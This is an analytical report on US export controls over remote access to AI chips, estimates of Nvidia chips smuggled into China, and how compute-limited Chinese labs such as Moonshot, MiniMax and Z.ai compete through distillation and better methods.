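A lab that stayed just within the limit, with 758 H100s, could still train a useful model. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which those chips would provide in about five months. A run the size of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 would take them ten years at 25% of peak speed. The limit therefore allows experiments, small models and modest online services, but not frontier training.

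To stop companies from avoiding the threshold by renting many small clusters, the rule adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. ByteDance would need more than 1,100 unlinked sites below the threshold to replace the projected Oracle cluster, which would be unworkable for a single training run. Inference is easier to split up, but an operator that sent requests to whichever sites were less busy would be balancing workloads, which is part of the definition.

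The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A cloud company might import chips for local customers and later rent them to a Chinese customer. If that takes it over the threshold, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if it took no part in the original export. American controls often exempt foreign products with a small share of American content, but that exemption doesn't apply here.

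### Five countries and several exemptions

A separate part of the rule deals with chips that might leave a data centre. Exporters must now get a licence before sending such chips to Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand, even if the customer has no link to China. BIS designated these five countries for an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026).

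Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the supplier reports the transactions, so Oracle can still receive chips in Malaysia without a country licence. But the exemption covers only the part of the rule about countries, so it doesn't allow Oracle to use those chips for ByteDance above the threshold. The exemption favours American cloud companies over Malaysian and Singaporean ones. SemiAnalysis had expected the Diffusion Rule to have a similar effect.

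ByteDance may benefit more from another exemption, for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. TikTok depends on such a system, which, like Meta's, may need many chips. But the chips that rank videos can later be used to train a language model, and the two uses may look much the same from outside the data centre. To enforce the exemption, BIS would need to know what data-centre customers run, or trust operators to report it.

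The rule also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. No chip is exported in that case, so a rule on chip exports doesn't apply. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap by covering the access itself. The House has passed it, but if the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

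### The first two weeks

Suppliers became more cautious than the rule required. On 26 November, CNBC reported that companies selling Nvidia chips had told smaller cloud companies they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). The rule would have allowed a few hundred chips, and Nvidia's own earlier condition would have allowed Chinese companies up to half. Sellers can't easily check who uses a chip after delivery, so a complete ban is their safest policy.

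Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders. Nanos and colleagues add that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips and that banks had paused loans for related projects.

SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If those contracts run for three years at $3.96 an hour per GB300, they would cover about 120,000 GB300s, roughly half of the projected Oracle cluster. The figure combines delays and cancellations, so operators waiting for a licence may still deliver some of that business.

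If those contracts run for three years at $3.96 an hour, the sum would rent about 120,000 GB300s, or roughly half of the projected Oracle cluster. But the figure doesn't separate delays from cancellations, and an operator waiting for a licence may still deliver.

Prices moved less than these reports might suggest. Thousands of B300s went up for sale, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, and B300 rental prices fell about 7% in a month. Only the last week of that month came after the rule took effect, so Nvidia's earlier limit or ordinary fluctuation may explain part of the fall. GPU rental prices in general had risen about 30% by May. If the rule has freed much capacity, other customers seem to be absorbing most of it.

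### Arguments over the rule

BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of its controls on shipping chips. That is hard to dispute if the controls are meant to limit the compute available for Chinese frontier models, since it makes little sense to stop ByteDance from buying 1,000 chips while letting it rent 250,000.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (蔺, 2026, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion': Chinese foreign ministry*). The complaint about jurisdiction has some substance, because the rule can stop a Malaysian company from serving a Chinese one with chips made in Taiwan. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from an understanding between the two countries' leaders, and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, 2026, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access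 to advanced semiconductors*). The threat came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Trump (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*), so it may have been partly a bargaining position.

Cloud companies will bear much of the rule's cost. A data-centre developer typically signs a large tenant, borrows against the expected rent and repays the loan over years. If DayOne lost the customer that provides 69% of its revenue, it would still have to repay its loans. Operators with a wider range of customers are safer, and Asian operators have begun seeking American customers. The worldwide shortage of compute should help operators replace lost tenants, though new tenants may want a lower price or a different location.

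Enforcement will depend heavily on what operators know about their customers. A Chinese company could rent through an intermediary or move its headquarters to Singapore, and BIS would then have to identify the ultimate parent. The Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or additions to the Entity List, the American blacklist of foreign organisations.

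The rule may also change where Chinese labs train and run their models. SemiAnalysis expects them to train more at home and run more inference abroad, AIAIAI.FYI reports, because training needs one large cluster, which the rule now restricts, while a company can serve users from small ones. Chinese chips are better suited to inference than to training, so the labs would need their scarce Nvidia chips in China for training, which is also how Beijing wanted them to use the H200s it let in.

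### The deadline of 17 February 2027

Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise, the rule says, they will "face future export restrictions". An operator without a licence therefore more clearly risks losing future chip deliveries than being barred from continuing its current service. An operator with all the chips it needs might keep its Chinese tenant, but one that plans to expand could hardly take the risk. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, so operators may challenge them.

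Nobody outside the companies and the government can know before the deadline how many operators have applied, how many licences BIS will grant, or whether ByteDance will lose its largest clusters. The terms may also change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, which leaves it 29 days to revise the rule before the deadline. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues.

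## Megaspeed and smuggled chips: estimating what reached China illegally

Chinese companies can also get Nvidia's best chips illegally, through middlemen who buy them in other countries and ship them into China. Nobody publishes figures for this trade, so estimates rely on court cases, customs records and interviews with sellers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China, and slightly more than SpaceXAI was using at the time. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

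### Estimating the trade from both ends

Epoch AI made two separate estimates of chip smuggling into China, one based on chips leaving the lawful supply chain and the other on purchases by buyers in China, and then combined the results.

For the first estimate, it listed cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists had described, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Almost 90% of the H100e total comes from two cases: servers made by the American company Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and chips that Nvidia couldn't find when it audited Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (111,000 H100e).

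Some of these chips may never have reached China, while other smuggling never comes to light. Epoch AI corrects for both in a simulation that works roughly like this:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy of reports ÷ share of smuggling detected

If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all the others reached China, the total would be 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median assumptions, that reports are 80% accurate and that a quarter of smuggling comes to light, would raise it to about 610,000. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000.

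The estimate depends most on the detection rate. The same calculation gives 1.5 million H100e at a rate of 10% and 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI had to guess the rate, because nobody knows how many smugglers have never been caught. It based its guess partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25% and 33%. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than many illicit trades, because catching one repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments.

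The second estimate starts from vendors in China, where selling these chips is legal. Vendors advertise them, and reporters can ask what they have in stock. *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors for that year, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips a year, though a few very large vendors would raise the total. Epoch AI adds about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

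Two earlier estimates were somewhat lower. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, covered only 2024, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended the count to 2025. The table gives medians with 90% intervals in brackets, as Epoch AI reports them.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
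| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are fairly close, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 as its starting point, and Epoch AI took its range for sales per vendor from CNAS. Epoch AI's total in H100e is higher partly because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were the more powerful Blackwells.

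### What customs records add

Customs records provide a check that doesn't require guessing a detection rate. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch AI, September 2026), Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers imported from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, because a smuggler has to deceive officials in Malaysia but can declare the servers openly in China.

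In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion of servers contained about 141,000 H100e, or about $17,700 per H100e. At that price, the $3.2 billion Malaysian gap would represent about 180,000 H100e. Smuggled chips often cost 1.5 to 2 times as much, and if the Chinese records reflect those prices, the figure falls to between 90,000 and 120,000. The full range of 90,000 to 180,000 would be 14% to 27% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

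Trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, however. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis explain that China records imports by where the goods were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it sends them. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia can therefore appear in Chinese records as an import from Taiwan and in Taiwanese records as an export to Malaysia. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

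SemiAnalysis's own estimate is much higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. It says factories ship significantly more GPUs than data centres outside China appear to have installed. It also points out that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Ordinary servers can't account for all of this, because those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each. SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of such trade in public records for 2026.

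Under Epoch AI's power allowances, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.0 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 1.8 million if all were GB200s. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted the same 1.5 gigawatts to "up to 1.5 million" GPUs, which implies one kilowatt per chip, too little even for H100s.

Much of the difference between the SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimates probably comes from their dates. Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, while SemiAnalysis published its figure in November 2026. At the Supermicro price, $11 billion would buy another 620,000 H100e, for a total of nearly 1.3 million. That is probably too many, since prices rose steeply in 2026, but the calculation shows that both estimates could be about right.

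The estimates also differ in method. SemiAnalysis relies partly on private data that it sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't check the total. A GPU missing from a list of data centres may also be sitting in a warehouse. Epoch AI's estimate is older but much better documented.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed grew in three years from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company into one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to CNN reporting summarised in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It installed chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time.

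The dispute is about whether Megaspeed also sent chips to China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes an audit that Nvidia carried out in late 2025 at the US government's request. Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips and couldn't find the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

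Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but it didn't say how many it had found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, Epoch AI's list loses its second-largest case, and the rough calculation above falls from 610,000 H100e to about 430,000. The resale estimate would stay the same, because it counts sales in China regardless of who supplied the chips.

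A much larger allegation concerns Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025 and is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Two people who know her told The Information that she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. That would be about half the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. It is unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed bought.

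On 8 December 2026 prosecutors in New York linked Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the defendants diverted servers to China for customers that included Megaspeed. The new defendant, Shuwei Shao, allegedly used his own companies to hide that his orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants, but the Justice Department is investigating it. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao is a fugitive.

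The indictment also makes Epoch AI's count less certain. Epoch AI added the Supermicro and Megaspeed chips together because Megaspeed and the front company in the Supermicro case appeared to be separate businesses. If Megaspeed was behind some of the Supermicro orders, Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice. Megaspeed may also have obtained chips through other companies, in addition to the 136,000 it imported itself, in which case the count is too low.

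### Other prosecutions

In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two associates. They say the three sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company and used dummy servers to deceive inspectors after the real ones had left for China. Liaw is awaiting trial, and one of the associates, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is still at large.

The indictment says explicitly that $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China, all in April and May 2025. For the rest, prosecutors argue that the front company had nowhere to use so many servers. Grunewald reports that the company was a Bangkok firm called OBON and that its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts. All of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred megawatts. Epoch AI allows for anything from half to all of the $2.5 billion having reached China.

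Other cases are much smaller. Morales (2026), in *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*, describes indictments in Taiwan over a shipment from which authorities intercepted 56 servers but missed eight. In all, 74 servers reportedly reached China. The article values each at $4 million to $5 million, which fits a rack of 72 chips better than a server of eight, so the 74 servers could contain from about 600 to 5,300 chips.

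Few of these cases have led to convictions. One exception is the Hao Global case, where a plea deal supports Epoch AI's count of 1,776 H100s. Counting failed attempts can also make the trade look larger than it is. The House Select Committee on the CCP lists a March 2026 case in which three people allegedly tried to order 750 servers worth $170 million through Thai front companies. Nvidia told CRN that the three never received its GPUs (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

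### Nvidia's change of position

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that Nvidia's largest systems weigh nearly two tons and are easy to track. Quartz reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, contradicted him. Huang's argument was weak because Nvidia's chips also come in much smaller servers, and the government now alleges that smugglers fooled inspectors with replicas.

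Huang, who had returned as chief executive after resigning in November, took a different position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told senators he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He insisted that Nvidia had followed the law and had never knowingly diverted chips, and he blamed a long supply chain in which the smuggling happens among the customers of Nvidia's customers.

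He also said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang had known since 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. In June 2025, a month after Huang's denial, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after getting the impression that the company didn't want inspectors to open all its boxes. An investigation isn't proof of smuggling, but Huang had more reason for doubt in May 2025 than his statement suggested.

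Nvidia's general counsel had testified the day before, and The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) describes the two accounts as contradictory. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have built-in security mechanisms to help detect diversion. These mechanisms could also reduce the guesswork in estimates of smuggling.

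### What smuggled chips are worth to a lab

Many smuggled chips arrive in batches too small for training a large model. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips over about seven months. Many vendors in the *Wall Street Journal* investigation sold a few dozen chips a month. Such small batches are still useful for experiments and inference.

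Smuggled chips are also expensive. One broker reportedly arranged an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip including the servers. If prices are 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, a lab gets only half to two-thirds as many chips for its money. It also can't expect Nvidia to repair them. Lee and Li report in *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* that local sellers offer testing and after-sales support, and GamersNexus found independent repair shops that salvage parts from broken boards (*THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET*, 2025). This support may be good enough for inference, but relying on it is riskier for training, because a single fault can interrupt a run.

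But some orders are large enough for serious training. Those 2,400 H100s would have made a larger cluster than the one DeepSeek used to train V3. Quartz also describes plans to install more than 115,000 restricted chips in roughly three dozen data centres in western China, an average of about 3,200 per site, though the chips may never have arrived.

The evidence that leading labs use such clusters is more limited. It includes the allegation that DeepSeek trained on several thousand smuggled Blackwells. Grunewald also cites Chinese financing filings according to which Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the filings.

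If DeepSeek did have 5,000 Blackwells, the chips could have completed V4-Pro's pre-training in about five weeks at 25% of their peak 16-bit speed. A run the size of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 would have taken more than seven months. A cluster of that size would therefore help a Chinese lab a great deal, but it would not give the lab the resources of a leading American one. No single lab could use all 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's estimate, because the chips are spread among many owners.

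Smuggled chips can also help a lab indirectly by handling inference, so that the lab can keep its lawful Nvidia chips for training. But a lab can't easily plan a large cluster around a supply that may stop at any time. *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that smugglers began looking to Europe for chips after BIS tightened its rules for Southeast Asia in November 2026.

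## Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai: competing with a tenth of the compute

Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai are start-ups without ByteDance's money or a hedge fund backer like DeepSeek's. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models and earns most of its revenue by running them on its customers' own systems. MiniMax sells mainly to consumers, who use its companion chatbot and its video generator, Hailuo. MiniMax and Z.ai spend a small fraction of what leading American labs spend on compute. Moonshot publishes no accounts. Its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came close to the best American models on independent tests in October 2026.

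### What MiniMax and Z.ai spent

The table breaks down the research compute spending that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they went public. It uses Denain and Wu's median estimates of the share spent on final training runs, and adds their estimate for OpenAI.

| Lab | Period | Research compute | Final runs | Experiments and other research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
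| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | $189 million |

OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs but 41 times as much on everything else. For Z.ai, the ratios are about 18 and 24. So the small labs were further behind in experiments than in final runs. Z.ai's true total is somewhat higher, because its figure covers only fees paid to outside providers, not hardware it owns or leases.

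Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so each of the two had well under a tenth of Anthropic's budget. In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI used a smaller, tenfold gap to examine whether a lab could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying other labs' methods or training on the outputs of their models. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one.

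If copying saved a lot of research, labs that follow others should spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax's 23% fits this prediction, compared with OpenAI's 10%, but Z.ai's 12% is close to OpenAI's share. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a guess about its video models. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but the accounts show that MiniMax and Z.ai still had to do a lot of experimenting themselves.

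### Inventing and copying methods

Small training runs give a lab an advantage in inventing methods, because a risky idea wastes less money when it fails. A shortage of chips also gives its engineers a strong reason to save compute. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's compressed memory for conversations as an example of what such labs can produce.

But new methods have to be tested in experiments, and a lab with more compute can run more of them. Some inventions also bring larger gains at larger scale, including the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. Google developed the transformer, and OpenAI built the first reasoning model. Both companies had huge fleets of chips, though neither idea necessarily required one.

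Richer labs can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and finds the American salaries still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Chinese labs recruit younger staff. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese labs' technical job advertisements asked for 1.6 years of experience on average, while those of American labs asked for 5.5.

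Moonshot's K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro is based, gives an idea of how much compute better methods can save. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* puts its scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times K2's. If that means the same quality for 40% of the compute, it is a large gain for one generation. But American labs also improved their methods over the same period, so the gain relative to them is smaller and could be zero. Moonshot has also published K3's design and some of its software, which richer labs can now use.

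Copying an AI system takes less time than inventing one. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system within seven months from only an outline of the design. It scored 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that it took about half the compute.

Even a lab that understood a competitor's method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it, and the competitor would keep improving in the meantime. Rich labs also copy, possibly faster. Epoch AI relays a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of its announcement. Chinese labs publish more than American labs, so copying may help the Americans more.

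### What distillation can save

Distillation is the most promising of the three for a lab short of compute. In the strict sense, a small "student" model learns the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only a commercial model's text, so they use a looser version and train on that. Distillation helps followers more than the leader, because the lab with the best model has no better teacher to learn from.

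In the clearest public experiment, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, to transfer R1's reasoning to Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the results Epoch AI reports. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
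| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA. The smallest student still did well on MATH, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing on a four-choice test. Distillation therefore seems to reduce pre-training compute by a factor of a hundred or more when measured on MATH, but only severalfold when measured on GPQA. A lab that reports benchmarks selectively can make a distilled model look much closer to its teacher than it is.

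Epoch AI looked for evidence on broader abilities and found little. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models provide some further evidence. They are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models are clearly worse at recalling facts, however.

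From this, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad abilities severalfold, but not tenfold. The cases are hard to compare because one saved training data and the other made the model smaller, and neither converts neatly into compute. Labs also teach models to carry out long tasks mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, so a lab can't copy the whole skill from another model's text. And distillation stops working if the leading lab keeps its best model private.

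### The dispute over distillation

Early in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, the most of the three. At roughly 10,000 tokens per exchange, even 10 million exchanges would come to 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models. At Claude Opus 5.5's October price of $20 per million output tokens, they would cost $2 million, less than 2% of the cost of MiniMax's research compute for a year.

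Only Anthropic can see its usage records, and the independent evidence is thin. Some analysts compare how often models use particular words, and one could conclude from this that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often calls itself Claude. But the web is now full of AI-written text, so a model can pick up another model's habits, and even its name, without anyone deliberately collecting that model's outputs. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

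The US government made its own accusation in July, days after Moonshot released K3. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, as Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he said Moonshot ran an internal platform for "large scale distillation against US models" and switched between ways of accessing them to avoid detection. Kratsios accepted that distillation can be legitimate but objected to doing it covertly. Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment.

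The timing limits how much Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3 came out. Moonshot's chief executive, Zhilin Yang, had already described techniques behind K3 at an Nvidia conference in March, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026). Moonshot could have used Fable 5's outputs in the last weeks of post-training, where they might have helped a good deal, but it could hardly have used them to design the model or for most of its pre-training. It could have used older Claude models for longer.

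Kratsios also said that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used other GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. Buying the servers would have required a licence, while renting chips abroad was still mostly legal in July. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation. Like the allegations about DeepSeek's Blackwells, this one came without evidence that outsiders can check.

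### What is known about Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters and was the largest open model when it came out. For each token it uses 16 of its 896 experts, or about 104 billion parameters, more than twice as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and published its weights and a 47-page technical report eleven days later.

The report describes the design in detail but says little about resources. 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* notes that Moonshot did not disclose the number or type of chips used for pre-training, the training tokens or the chip-hours. The article guesses that Moonshot had several thousand Hopper-class chips, much like DeepSeek, and no large installation of GB200s. That conflicts with Kratsios's account, and neither side has published proof. Moonshot tested software on Nvidia's H200 and another vendor's chips, as 吕 (2026) describes in *Kimi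 K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, but such tests need only a few chips and don't show what the company trained on.

A rough calculation shows that the low guess is possible. If K3 trained on 33 trillion tokens, as V4-Pro did, pre-training took

6 × 104 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

That is about a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. 5,000 chips running at the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s would need about four months. So K3's existence doesn't prove that Moonshot had Blackwells, which are banned, though K3 would have been much easier to build with them.

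K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, is K3 with more post-training. By reusing K3, Moonshot AI avoided a second large pre-training run. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes "substantially larger post-training compute" and reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, but gives no compute figures. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that this is a launch post and not a technical report. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

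Kimi K3.1 Pro scored close to the frontier in independent tests when it came out. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 each for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). American labs had released stronger models by then, but Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in the index from time to time, so the two gaps may not be comparable.

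*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index from the same company, built for comparisons over time. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights, or 52 days before customers could first use the model. Amazon's open model Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind by the same measure. Amazon has more than a million AI chips of its own design, so plenty of compute doesn't guarantee a better model than Moonshot's.

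Results vary more by subject. On AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work, K3 came second to Fable 5. The British and American governments tested its hacking ability in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3.1 Pro did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it about level with an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks, even though Moonshot had deliberately reduced its ability to write working exploits.

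Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that no single set of benchmarks can measure the gap over several years, because every benchmark belongs to a particular period of AI development. They think nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

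Moonshot's results are better than a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute would get if compute alone determined results. They are still consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion that such a lab can get close to the frontier but probably can't compete for the lead. This is weak evidence, though, because nobody outside Moonshot knows whether it has more or less than a tenth of the leaders' compute.

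### Why users and reinforcement learning need so many chips

Moonshot had enough chips to train K3, one of the world's best models, but too few to serve everyone who wanted to pay for it. Three days after K3's release, the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. 钛媒体's *Kimi K3爆火引发“算力荒”，“不着急上市”的杨植麒急了？* reports that Moonshot blamed an unexpected shortage of compute and reserved its capacity for existing subscribers.

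A small lab can stretch a training run over more weeks. It can't do that with users, who expect an answer now and whose number grows with the model's success. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the chips needed are roughly

chips = tokens per day × 2 × active parameters ÷ (86,400 × operations per second achieved)

Suppose Moonshot processed a trillion tokens a day, a fortieth of the volume at Fireworks, a company that hosts open models. If H100s ran at 10% of their peak 8-bit speed, Moonshot would need about 12,000 of them in use every day, more than twice the 5,000 chips in the training example. It would need fewer if it reused computation for text that the model had already read.

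The model's size makes this harder. At 8 bits per parameter, K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 terabytes, so the weights alone fill the memory of 35 H100s. The model also produced 150 million tokens in Artificial Analysis' tests, compared with 87 million for the median model, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) found that K3 took nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. Part of the quality of Moonshot's models therefore comes from the compute used for each answer, which the lab has to provide again for every customer.

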